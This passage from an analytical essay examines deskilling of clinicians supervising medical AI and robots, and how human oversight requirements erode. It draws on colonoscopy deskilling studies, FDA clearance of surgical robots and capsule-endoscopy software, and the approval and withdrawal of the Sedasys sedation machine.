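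The third premise holds up well in surgery. A surgeon may have to take over because bleeding hides the view or the robot has damaged something. Some takeovers are milder, such as when a power fault stops the robot while the patient is in good condition, but a hospital can't count on every takeover being like that.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Plant operators usually have no manual plant to run, but a surgeon may operate with a robot one day and by hand the next. The surgeon also controls every movement of most surgical robots that the FDA had cleared by the end of 2023. Surgeons have therefore lost little manual practice to autonomy so far, except perhaps in hospitals that use a plan-following robot for nearly every case.

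Bainbridge also noticed that plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A surgeon who has watched the whole operation already has that feel, but even a skilled remote specialist lacks it when taking over a catheter stuck partway to the brain.

### Losing a skill and never having had it

| | Losing it | Never acquiring it |
|---|---|---|
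| Manual skill | A surgeon who used to shape bone by hand has become slow and clumsy at it | A surgeon trained on the robot has shaped very few bones by hand |
| Judgement | A doctor used to software that marks lesions searches less thoroughly without it | A trainee can check the software's plan but couldn't have drawn one up |

Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, explain why trainees are more exposed. An experienced surgeon can compare the software's recommendation with their years of practice. A trainee may have nothing to compare it with and so learn to verify answers without learning to produce them. In their example, a resident planning the treatment of a complex fracture near a joint receives the classification, fixation strategy and predicted outcome before having to think about any of them.

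Patients who supervise their own devices can also lack the skill to step in. Someone who has used a bionic pancreas since diagnosis may never have learned to calculate an insulin dose, which they will need to do when the pump fails.

Failure to acquire a skill takes longer to appear than loss of a skill, and is harder to detect because there is no earlier performance to compare with. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand. The ARTIC trial of capsule software similarly relied on experienced readers, so its results will be a poor guide to how well trainees perform if they have only read marked images.

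### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known measurement of skill after exposure to AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

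In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software at the end of 2021. The software then switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction, excluding each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction to allow doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

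The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower detection, and more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

Doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination before and 0.063 after, which is essentially no change. Cancers were too rare to compare. The study therefore found a decline in a respected measure of quality but not in the findings that matter most to patients, though it was too small to rule out a decline in those findings.

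### Was it a loss of skill?

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, gave reasons for doubt in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. New technology also tends to bring other changes to a clinic, and the study didn't measure these.

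The workload objection is weakened by the possibility that doctors were replacing screening work with diagnostic work. The study counted only diagnostic examinations, and Budzyń and colleagues attribute the rise in their number mainly to Poland suspending its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list. But the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check whether anyone was hurrying. The new patients may also have differed from the old ones, and the reason for the examination was unknown in 37% of cases.

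In the supplementary analysis, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, less than the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. An earlier trial of the same system had found a relative improvement of about 20%, which would have raised the 28.4% to about 34%. The doctors' own searching may have deteriorated so much that the software only partly made up for it. Or something else, such as the mix of patients, may have lowered detection whether the AI was on or off. Separating the two explanations would have required a group of doctors who worked through the same months without AI.

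The fall was also uneven. Detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women in the group, who accounted for about two-thirds of the total decline. Among the 14 men it dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that centres with high initial rates may have fallen furthest because of regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually high results to be followed by more typical ones. That could explain why some fell more than others, but it explains the overall decline only if the group's initial rate was unusually high for them.

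Osmani also asked whether someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. Each doctor performed about 40 examinations with AI during the period analysed, or perhaps 60 including those left out, interspersed with a similar number without it. That seems far too few to undo the skill built over more than 2,000 earlier examinations. If the effect is real, a change of habit is a more likely cause. Doctors used to seeing a box around each polyp may search less actively when the AI is off. Budzyń and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when they had AI. A habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but either could lead doctors to miss polyps when they work without AI.

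van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, prefer to speak of "skill reallocation". On this view, doctors who leave some of the spotting to software can spend more attention on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. They consider this unsafe only if institutions don't preserve the abilities people need when the software is absent or wrong. That is a sensible way to think about a division of labour, but in the Polish examinations the software was absent, and nothing took over the part the doctors had supposedly handed to it.

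Budzyń and two of his co-authors replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses and that better trials should determine "whether this effect is genuine". They conceded that such trials need careful control conditions and must account for changes over time, the areas where their own study is weakest.

### Two studies that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. This is a simpler measure than the adenoma detection rate because it doesn't need a laboratory result.

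| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor performed each examination. They did better while using the AI but seem to have learned nothing lasting from it.

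The result is reassuring but doesn't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors reached the third phase an average of about a year and a half after the first, and three of them contributed 25 or fewer examinations to it. Doctors at that stage might have been expected to improve with practice, so a steady detection rate could hide a failure to learn, although Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection stopped improving after their first 300 colonoscopies.

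Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing could explain why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may be temporary. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), casts doubt on that explanation. It analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at one centre where half the rooms had AI. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline over three years, even though AI remained in use in the others. However, doctors could have improved for other reasons in that time, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

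A letter on the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. Doctors found more large adenomas, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer, in the group examined without AI. That group may also have included more patients with cancer to begin with, since the study matched patients statistically instead of assigning them at random. If the letter is right, though, a supervisor's detection rate could hold steady while their attention to dangerous lesions got worse.

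Sánchez's review found only one study with direct evidence on skill retention after exposure to AI, the Polish one, although the Japanese study had already appeared. Vaishya and Vaish go further in their editorial, writing that detection has declined when doctors returned to unaided practice after a period with AI. They don't mention the Norwegian trial, which tested this and found no decline. One colonoscopy study found a decline and two found none, so the colonoscopy evidence doesn't justify treating deskilling as an established effect.

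### Surgery: argued but not measured

Surgical writers mostly argue from evidence in other fields. *The digital scalpel* asks whether surgeons will lose the ability to identify anatomy if software does it for them. It supports the concern with pilots' experience of autopilot but includes no measurements of surgeons. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* is more careful, calling the erosion of manual skill by AI a plausible hazard that is "not yet established" in cardiac surgery and should not be presented as a demonstrated outcome.

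The same caution applies to autonomous robots. The trials of STAR and of SRT-H, the gallbladder robot, measured what the machines could do and did not follow surgeons for years to see whether they could still stitch a bowel or clip a duct by hand. The colonoscopy studies are a weak substitute because they measured how well doctors search a picture, and a surgeon who takes over from a robot also needs a steady hand and a feel for how tissue responds.

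Ordinary robotic surgery can already limit how much trainees practise, and autonomy adds to the problem. Whoever sits at the console of a teleoperated robot makes the movements, so a trainee practises only while the senior surgeon gives up the controls. While a plan-following robot cuts, neither of them practises cutting. A trainee might therefore log a hundred robotic operations but have done very little of the surgery. A training programme could measure practice better by recording the minutes each trainee spends at the controls and counting separately the operations they complete by hand.

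*Training future endoscopists*, a survey of American doctors training in gastroenterology, found that many already use detection software in colonoscopy, and nearly 82% wanted every programme to offer it. Most thought it should be introduced in the second year or later, presumably so that trainees learn to search without it first. The survey records only opinions, and the paper recommends larger studies of how AI affects skill development.

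### Practice without the machine

The simplest remedy is to switch the machine off regularly. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend "deliberate AI-off practice" in routine work or simulation. In another letter in the same exchange, Levartovsky and Kopylov call for such sessions for trainees.

After the software arrived, the Polish doctors still performed 47% of their colonoscopies without it, far more than any hospital would schedule for practice. If they did get worse, that much unassisted work didn't prevent it. But in Japan, where half the rooms had no AI, detection did not decline. The unassisted examinations in Poland were ordinary ones. Sessions in which someone checks what the doctor missed might work better, but none of these studies tested them.

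Doctors who do some procedures without AI to keep up their skills may miss growths that AI would have helped them find. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, a doctor who performs 500 colonoscopies a year, 50 of them without AI, would find adenomas in about four fewer patients a year than if they always used AI. Many of the missed adenomas would probably be small growths that might never have become cancer.

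Patients could also lose almost nothing when doctors practise without AI. In the Norwegian trial, AI made no significant difference to what experienced doctors found. But GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that detection improved in a randomised roll-out of the same brand of software at American veterans' hospitals, where 42 sites received it and 97 served as controls. Patients therefore lose little from practice without AI unless the software adds much to detection, and they lose most where doctors depend on it.

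To keep surgeons in practice, a hospital would have to decide which patients get the manual operation. If the robot's results are no better than a good surgeon's, the hospital can offer both. But if the robot is clearly better, it is hard to defend asking a patient to accept a worse operation so that the surgeon can practice, and simulation becomes the main alternative.

### Simulated failures

Simulation lets surgeons practice handling emergencies they might meet once in a career, without putting patients at risk. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* recommends rehearsing loss of navigation, corrupted data, wrong prompts, device failure, emergency conversion to open surgery, and disagreement between the software and what the surgeon finds.

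Older randomised trials support part of this. The same review reports that virtual-reality training improved performance in the operating room, and that surgeons who trained on a simulator to a set standard later sutured better in keyhole surgery. These trials show that people can learn ordinary surgical tasks this way, but not that a surgeon who rehearses a robot's failure will handle a real one better, which is what matters for supervision.

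Bainbridge thought a crude simulator could teach the basic behavior of a process, but only a highly realistic one could teach fast, accurate reactions. Supervisors need much less realistic training for a bone mill that stops and waits than for a robot that has just cut an artery. Nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, so she argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies instead of set responses to particular faults. She found it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence.

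Simulator training is likely to require staff time above all, because surgeons can't operate while they rehearse, and a realistic rehearsal also needs the nurses and the anaesthetist. Bainbridge observed that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at intervening. It will be difficult to explain to hospital managers why the operators of a robot that fails only once in a thousand operations need more training than those of a less reliable one.

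### Testing without the machine

Vaishya and Vaish propose regular "AI-off" tests in which trainees reach a diagnosis and a plan before seeing the software's answer. They compare this with closed-book oral examinations and with aviation, where the American regulator expects pilots to keep up their manual flying. They present no trial of such tests. A test mainly shows whether trainees have the skill, and those who fail still need to practise.

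Testing a doctor's unassisted skill on real patients takes too long. A clinic would need about 825 unassisted examinations by one doctor before a fall in skill, and another 825 after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in that doctor's detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4% at the usual level of statistical significance. The Polish study averaged 76 per doctor across both periods. A doctor could be tested in an afternoon on a fixed set of recorded videos with known lesions, but this would test only whether they recognise a lesion, not whether they steer the camera well enough to find it. The equivalent test for a surgeon supervising a bone mill would be to finish a half-finished plastic bone with hand tools.

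Before testing supervisors, a hospital should decide what happens to those who fail. It could bar them from supervising the robot until they have retrained, which may mean cancelling operations, or let them continue while a colleague who still operates by hand is on call. Bainbridge considered that arrangement and pointed out that the expert on call will also lose the skill without practice.

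## How an oversight requirement is loosened

An oversight requirement can loosen in four ways: someone rewrites the rule, staff stop following it, one person supervises more machines or does so from farther away, or the duty passes to someone with less training. A hospital that has to cancel operations whenever a supervisor fails a skills test has a motive to ask less of its supervisors.

Two of the cases in this table involve Sedasys, a machine that sedated patients during colonoscopy and other endoscopies. The FDA approved it in 2013, and its manufacturer discontinued it in 2016.

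| What changes | Medical case | Erosion or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the rule | The FDA lets specially trained nurses give the sedative propofol with Sedasys | Open withdrawal of part of a check, with published reasons |
| Practice, under the same text | A clinic's readers view only the marked images of a capsule video | Erosion, unless the clinic says so and has evidence |
| The number of machines, or the distance | An anaesthetist elsewhere in the building backs up Sedasys patients instead of sitting with each one | Open withdrawal at first; erosion if rooms are added and nobody reconsiders |
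| The supervisor's training | A bystander uses a public defibrillator | Open withdrawal |

A change to a written rule is the easiest to notice because it leaves a dated document, but it may still be poorly justified. The EU publicly postponed Article 14, its human oversight requirement for high-risk AI, to August 2028, but the postponement doesn't show that patients are safe without that oversight.

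Cases where practice departs from a requirement but the text stays the same are harder to classify. A clinic whose capsule readers watch only the marked images, as those in the ARTIC trial did, is eroding the check if its protocol still promises a full review. But a hospital can also depart from a label openly, by publishing its reasons so that readers can disagree with them. In *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy*, Lin, La Selva and colleagues (2017) reported that 1.4% of their 2,677 Sedasys patients, about 37 people, were sicker than the approved use allowed. The team explained that these patients had conditions, such as kidney or liver disease, that it didn't expect to make sedation riskier.

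The number of machines per supervisor can change without violating the wording of the requirement. The FDA required an anaesthesia professional to be "immediately available" to Sedasys users, and defined this as being on site to respond to an emergency. The definition sets no response time and no limit on how many rooms one person may cover. An anaesthetist who is two floors away and busy with her own patient arguably satisfies it. A supervisor thousands of miles from a cataract robot would not, but only because this rule requires the supervisor to be on site.

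A task can also stay restricted to highly trained people despite evidence that others could do it. In the United States, the label for propofol limits its use to people with training in general anaesthesia. Lin and colleagues cite studies in which nurses gave it safely for endoscopy, and list the drug's label, insurers' rules, hospital credentialing and fear of lawsuits as the obstacles. *Sedation for routine gastrointestinal endoscopic procedures*, a review by Lin (2017), still describes the question as controversial.

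### Predicate creep

The devices covered by a rule can also change while its wording stays the same, because a 510(k) clearance compares each device only with its predicate. Lee and colleagues describe *predicate creep* as "a repetitive cycle of technology changes between 510(k) clearances", which may end with a very complex device reaching the market quite suddenly.

An oversight requirement can loosen over successive clearances because small differences between devices add up. Suppose reviewers could score autonomy from 0 to 100 and accepted any device within 10 points of its predicate, the earlier device it is compared with. Five clearances could take a product line from 10 to 60 without any reviewer seeing a step larger than 10 points. Each time, the manufacturer could truthfully write that a surgeon supervises the robot, even though the surgeon had gone from moving the tool to watching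 it.

The FDA has cleared surgical robots with very different capabilities as Class II devices through the 510(k) route. The first, cleared in 1993, was AESOP, an arm that positions an endoscope. By 2015 the agency had also cleared TSolution One, which plans a bone cut and makes it. Lee and colleagues don't trace a line of predicates between the two, so the pair shows how much devices in the class can vary but doesn't prove that TSolution One resulted from predicate creep.

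Capsule software has a real predicate chain, though it is very short so far. The FDA order for ProScan created a new device type, the "gastrointestinal capsule endoscopy analysis software device", and put ProScan and any substantially equivalent product in Class II. Deep Capsule then used ProScan as its predicate.

| | ProScan, December 2023 | Deep Capsule, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Route | De Novo | 510(k) |
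| Main clinical study | Prospective, 133 patients at 14 centres | Retrospective, 330 examinations from seven centres |
| Lesion-free patients whom the software flagged | 56 of 89, in a separate bench test | 40 of 40 |
| Label on watching the full video | "As clinically appropriate" in one place, "always" in another | The same |

Innolitics (2026) describes Deep Capsule's study as retrospective. The two products faced different tests, so the third row does not compare them fairly. Still, software that flagged every healthy patient counted as equivalent to software that had flagged 63%.

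The second product is no more autonomous than the first, since both mark images and leave the diagnosis to a doctor. But its label repeats the first label's contradictory instruction about the full video, and a third manufacturer could now copy that instruction from either product. If most clinics have stopped watching full videos by then, the label will still describe a check that hardly anyone performs.

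The FDA's special controls offer some protection against this because they apply to every device of a type, however long the chain grows. A special control that required a test of the supervising human would stop each new product from relying on an old assumption. Lee and colleagues suggest using levels of autonomy to decide what a manufacturer must show before a more advanced robot counts as equivalent. They also discuss sending the most autonomous robots through premarket approval, but warn that the time and cost could keep out smaller companies. A cheaper remedy might be to make manufacturers compare each device with the first in its chain as well as the latest.

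### What happens to the full review when staffing changes

Capsule software can remove a check through the staff timetable, without anyone deciding to remove it. Al-Juhani and colleagues used reading times from eight studies to calculate how many videos one person could finish in an eight-hour day. The last column below adds the time that person would need to read the day's videos in full.

| Software | Videos a day, unassisted | Videos a day, assisted | Hours to read the assisted day's videos in full |
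|---|---|---|---|
| ProScan | 14.2 | 126.3 | 71 |
| ExpressView, version 3 | 6.8 | 36.9 | 44 |
| ExpressView, earlier version | 12.1 | 24.4 | 16 |
| Omni Mode | 11.3 | 26.8 | 19 |
| TOP100 | 20.9 | 252.6 | 97 |
| OMOM's software | 16.2 | 208.7 | 103 |

A reader who spends 3.8 minutes on each video with ProScan can finish about 126 in an eight-hour day. Reading the same videos in full, at 33.7 minutes each, would take about 71 hours, or nearly nine working days. In practice, a reader would finish fewer than 126 a day, because they also need time for breaks, writing reports and talking to patients.

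A more ordinary clinic might receive 30 videos a week. Reading them all in full takes about 17 hours, while reading only the marked images takes about two. A manager who sees this will probably assign the other 15 hours to different work, such as clearing the waiting list for colonoscopy. Readers then no longer have time to review every video in full, even if the protocol still requires it and they would all like to comply.

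This is an inference from reading times. Al-Juhani and colleagues did not observe anyone's workload, and none of their eight studies measured costs or the use of resources, so these studies can't show that a hospital has cut its readers' hours. The inference does lead to a simple test. If a clinic schedules $m$ minutes per video, and reading the marked images takes 3.8 of them, the largest share of videos that anyone could also have read in full is

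$$\text{share} = \frac{m - 3.8}{33.7}$$

At ten minutes per video, the share is 18%. An auditor could calculate this from the rota without watching anyone read the videos. If the protocol requires a full review of every video, the clinic needs to schedule 37.5 minutes for each, which is longer than it needed before it bought the software.

Even a modest check adds a lot of time when each video is read for only four minutes. If the clinic with 30 videos a week read three of them in full, chosen at random, that would add about 1.7 hours to the two it already spends. This is small compared with the 15 hours saved, but a manager who has got used to two hours will see a request to nearly double the reading time.

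### Sedasys and the anaesthetist down the corridor

The FDA was unusually explicit about loosening a check when it approved Sedasys. Propofol works and wears off quickly, but too much can stop a patient's breathing. American endoscopy units therefore had two main choices. A nurse could give older sedatives under the gastroenterologist's direction, or an anaesthesia professional could come in to give propofol. Sedasys gave the gastroenterologist's own team a way to use propofol.

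The machine monitored oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. Every few minutes it prompted the patient, by voice and vibration, to squeeze a handset, and a slow squeeze suggested deepening sedation. If the patient's oxygen or breathing began to fall, the machine paused the drug and later resumed it at a lower rate. If the fall became serious, it stopped the drug, and a clinician had to restart it. The machine could reduce the dose by itself, but every increase required a person.

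In May 2009, an advisory panel voted 8 to 2 to recommend approving the device with conditions. The panel unanimously backed one condition, that a team member with at least a nurse's training should do nothing except monitor the device and manage the patient's airway. The FDA still refused approval, and FDA (2011) set out procedures for a hearing on that refusal.

The FDA's main worry was that some patients in the trial had been sedated more deeply than intended. The manufacturer, Ethicon, proposed training nurses and gastroenterologists to handle this, but had not tested the training in a clinical study. The trial of about 1,000 patients otherwise went well. Lin and colleagues report that 5.8% of the Sedasys group had adverse events, compared with 8.7% of those on the older drugs. The FDA also accepted that the machine reduced episodes of low oxygen. It still wanted someone on hand who could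 rescue a patient who stopped breathing, because the machine could not.

The May 2013 approval was a compromise. An independent body developed a training course with simulated emergencies, and the FDA still required an anaesthesia professional on site until studies showed that the course worked. Johnson & Johnson, Ethicon's parent company, announced that it would offer Sedasys only to facilities with such a professional immediately available.

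### The conditions for removing the anaesthetist

Ethicon had to run two studies after approval, and the FDA stated in advance which results would keep the restriction in place.

The first was to enrol 866 patients and record how the staff responded to every low-oxygen alarm. The FDA expected a response to all of them, and a single confirmed failure would be enough to keep the anaesthetist. This was a severe standard. Suppose that 840 patients completed the study, that each set off one alarm, and that staff missed only one alarm in a thousand. The chance of a perfect record would be

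$$0.999^{840} \approx 0.43$$

so even this very attentive staff would probably fail.

The second study was to enrol 7,430 patients and count how often an anaesthesia professional had to rescue one by hand. Two rescues would keep the restriction, as would one if poor training had caused it. The odd number of patients follows from the target, which was to show that rescues were no more frequent than 1 in 1,000. At exactly that rate, the expected number among 7,430 patients is 7.43, and the chance of seeing at most one is

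$$e^{-7.43}(1 + 7.43) \approx 0.005$$

A machine that needed a rescue once in 1,000 patients would therefore almost certainly fail, but one that needed a rescue only once in 5,000 would also fail about 44% of the time. The FDA had chosen to risk keeping an anaesthetist unnecessarily to avoid removing one who was still needed.

Neither study resolved the question. FDA's *Post-Approval Studies (PAS) Database* lists both as terminated. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Sedasys Post Approval Study Users Response to System Alarms* lists 51 patients enrolled in the alarm study at one location and gives no reason for stopping it.

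The best evidence from routine use comes from a study of 2,677 patients by Lin and colleagues at Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle. Two patients needed brief breathing support through a mask. In one of those cases the gastroenterologist called for an anaesthesiologist, but the patient recovered before the anaesthesiologist had to intervene. Neither case counts as a rescue by the FDA's measure, but the true rescue rate could still be about 1 in 900, so the study was too small to meet the FDA's standard. Five of its authors had also consulted for the manufacturer.

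### Why Sedasys failed

Ethicon left the business in March 2016. It cited its investment priorities and denied that safety had played a part, Gapinski (2016) reported in a trade magazine for outpatient surgery. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* lists a Class I recall, the most serious kind, that began in May 2015, but doesn't give the reason for the recall or connect it with Ethicon's decision to leave.

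The way insurers pay for colonoscopy was probably a major reason Sedasys sold poorly. Carl Noback, medical director of an anaesthesia company, told Gapinski that Sedasys cost $150 to $200 per case, compared with $600 to $2,000 for an anaesthesia professional. But the professional charged a separate fee, while the cost of Sedasys came out of the fixed payment the facility received for the whole procedure. A centre using it for 2,000 patients a year would have spent $300,000 to $400,000 of its own money, and any saving on anaesthetists would have gone mostly to insurers. Loma Linda University Medical Center first used the machine for every eligible colonoscopy patient, then limited it to those who were hard to sedate, because it cost more per case and took longer to set up.

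NCSES's *Case study*, from an American government statistics centre, instead attributes the failure to a lack of demand and to opposition from the American Society of Anesthesiologists. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* points to the design: the machine could only lower the dose, it was slow for short procedures, and its limit of moderate sedation left patients and doctors dissatisfied. The same review reports that patients and doctors preferred the machine to the older sedatives, so they were presumably dissatisfied because an anaesthetist can give deeper sedation.

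The oversight requirement may have contributed too. A hospital with operating theatres usually has an anaesthetist in the building, but a small endoscopy centre might have to hire one, and would then save little by using the machine. William Landess, a nurse anaesthetist who ran anaesthesia services for a hospital group, told Gapinski that some centres had wanted to use Sedasys in place of an anaesthesia provider, which he called "off-label and dangerous". He named no centre, and his profession had an interest in the matter. But if he is right, there was pressure to erode the requirement before the studies that might have justified removing it had made much progress.

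A clinic that pays its own capsule readers benefits from any time they save, so it has a reason to drop the full review whether or not anyone has shown that this is safe. With Sedasys, by contrast, the facility had little to gain from dropping the anaesthetist's visit, and the change stalled even though the early results were good.

### The defibrillator on the wall

The oversight requirement for defibrillators in public places has been loosened much further. Giving an electric shock to restore a normal heartbeat was once a doctor's task, but a passer-by in a railway station may now do it with a machine from a box on the wall.

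Bystanders can use an automated external defibrillator because the machine does the part that once required medical training. It reads the heart's rhythm through pads on the chest and advises a shock only if it detects a rhythm that a shock can end. The bystander has to recognise that someone has collapsed, attach the pads, keep people clear and, on many models, press a button. Bystanders who can't read a heart trace can't check the machine's diagnosis, and nobody expects them to.

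Sedasys could adjust the sedative dose, but if the patient stopped breathing, a person still had to open the airway, and the FDA doubted that the new users had that skill. Passing a duty to someone less trained is much easier to defend when the machine does the difficult step, which Sedasys did not.

A defibrillator is also easier to test than Ethicon's device. Engineers can run its software on thousands of stored heart traces and count its mistakes with no patient at risk, and can separately watch untrained people attach the pads to a dummy. Ethicon needed thousands of real patients because it had to find out how often a newly trained team would face a rare emergency it couldn't handle.

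It also matters what would happen to the patient without the device. Someone in ventricular fibrillation will usually die within minutes without a shock, so a bystander who gives one is not taking a clinician's place. A colonoscopy patient can wait for an anaesthetist or have a different sedative.

### Making the loosening visible

The alarm study for Sedasys would have recorded what supervisors did at each alarm. Most hospitals could collect similar data from their existing records, though each kind of record can be misleading.

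| Record | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How often clinicians change or reject the machine's output | A slide towards automatic approval | Better software produces the same slide |
| Time spent on each review | Reviews too short to be complete | A video can be open with nobody watching it |
| Machines per supervisor, hour by hour | Attention spread too thin | A daily average hides the busiest hour |
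| Where the supervisor is, and what else they are doing | Help that couldn't arrive in time | A rota lists who is on duty, not who is free |
| Full review of a random sample | Errors that the machine and its supervisor both miss | Rare errors take years to show up |

Records of overrides and review times are more useful together. If overrides fall while review times stay the same, the software may well have improved. If both fall in the month the clinic doubled its list, the readers have probably stopped checking.

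One anaesthetist could in principle cover many rooms. At the Seattle rate of one call in 2,677 colonoscopies, a unit doing 100 procedures a day would call an anaesthetist about once every five weeks, and two calls at the same moment would be extremely rare. The more likely problem is that the anaesthetist is in the middle of another operation when a call comes, which a hospital would miss if it recorded only the ratio of machines to supervisors.

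Anyone who decides to drop a check should also state what would bring it back. For Sedasys, the FDA instead stated which results would prevent the check from being removed. A clinic that stops reading full capsule videos could commit to resuming if, for example, its random sample revealed more than a set number of missed serious lesions, or if the manufacturer updated the software. The clinic should set that number before seeing any results, so that they can't influence its choice.

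To be 95% confident that the software hides a serious lesion in fewer than 1% of videos, a small clinic would need to read about 300 videos in full and find no serious lesion that the software had hidden. At three a week, that would take nearly two years, and a software update in the meantime could make the early readings obsolete. Clinics using the same version could pool their samples, and a hundred of them reading at that rate would reach 300 in a week.

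A condition for restoring a check is of little use if nobody can still perform the check. Virginia Mason had used Sedasys for about three months by December 2014, and after that almost no outpatients there received the older sedatives. When Ethicon withdrew the machine in 2016, the staff had been away from the old method for little more than a year, and most could presumably resume it. A clinic that had read only marked images for ten years would have to find people who had once read whole videos, or train new ones, before it could restore full reading.

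## The argument for withdrawing the human

A clinic that can't easily restore a check needs a good reason for dropping it. The best general argument for removing a supervising clinician has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The machine does the task better than the clinician would.
2. A clinician who supervises the machine doesn't improve its results.
3. The hospital knows enough about the machine's rare failures to accept them.
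4. Keeping the supervisor therefore costs patients something and gains them nothing.

The argument assumes that the machine does the task at least as well as the clinician, that supervision doesn't improve the results, and that the machine's rare failures are understood. If the clinician did the task better, the hospital could drop the machine instead. If supervision improved the results, dropping it would harm patients. If nobody understood the rare failures, good average results could hide a disaster that a supervisor would have prevented. Supervision also leaves patients worse off when supervisors stop a machine that was right, or spend hours watching it that they could have spent treating someone else.

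*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita et al., 2026) accepts part of this reasoning, arguing that a surgeon who keeps ignoring a strongly validated system without a defensible reason may be as irresponsible as one who follows it uncritically.

### Cutting well and deciding whether to cut

Software already outperforms individual clinicians at some narrow tasks. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's software on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The software flagged 54.1% of the cancers found over 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each mammogram. It correctly cleared 94.3% of cases without cancer, compared with the radiologist's 95.2%. *Image-based artificial intelligence for preoperative differentiation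 of pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis* pooled eight studies in which software detected 88% of pancreatic cancers and clinicians detected 77%, though the studies did not formally test the difference.

But accuracy varies between places. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, puts the average accuracy of software working alone at 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A new screening programme could expect anything from 0.73 to 0.96, so it would have to test the software on its own patients. The meta-analysis concludes that nobody has yet produced the evidence needed to replace radiologists.

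A surgical robot can be better than a surgeon at performing a step without being better at deciding whether to take it. SRT-H, the gallbladder robot, completed every clip and cut in its eight test procedures. But before clipping anything in a patient, a surgeon should establish the *critical view of safety*, which means clearing away enough tissue to see that only two structures, the duct and the artery, enter the gallbladder. Clipping the wrong duct does far more harm than placing a clip slightly crookedly on the right one. If inflammation makes the view impossible to establish, the surgeon may need to stop, call a colleague or do a smaller operation.

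Human surgeons don't always follow this rule either. *White paper robotic cholecystectomy* (2026) lists variable adherence to the critical view among the problems of robotic gallbladder removal. OR Manager (2023), a trade publication, reported on a nationally representative study whose results cast doubt on the assumption that robots make the operation inherently safer. If surgeons controlled the robots in that study, as they do with the da Vinci, better instruments alone may not prevent the worst mistakes.

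Better planning doesn't guarantee better outcomes either. In a lung surgery study described by Leivaditis and colleagues, surgeons who planned a segmentectomy, the removal of one segment of the lung, using AI-made 3D images carried out the planned procedure in 97.3% of cases, compared with 80.0% for those using ordinary scans. But the patients' outcomes were largely the same.

The same review describes a more direct test of judgement, in which five language models answered questions about 15 complex heart operations. They averaged 0.92 out of 1 for understanding the scenario but only 0.51 for patient safety. The best performer, OpenAI's o1, dates from 2024, so newer models may do much better.

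The claim that the machine does better than a surgeon is plausible for a defined step, such as milling a cavity to a plan, but mostly untested for deciding whether to take that step. A hospital that accepted the rest of the argument could stop having a surgeon watch the cutting and still need one to decide whether the patient should have the operation.

### Whether people improve a better machine

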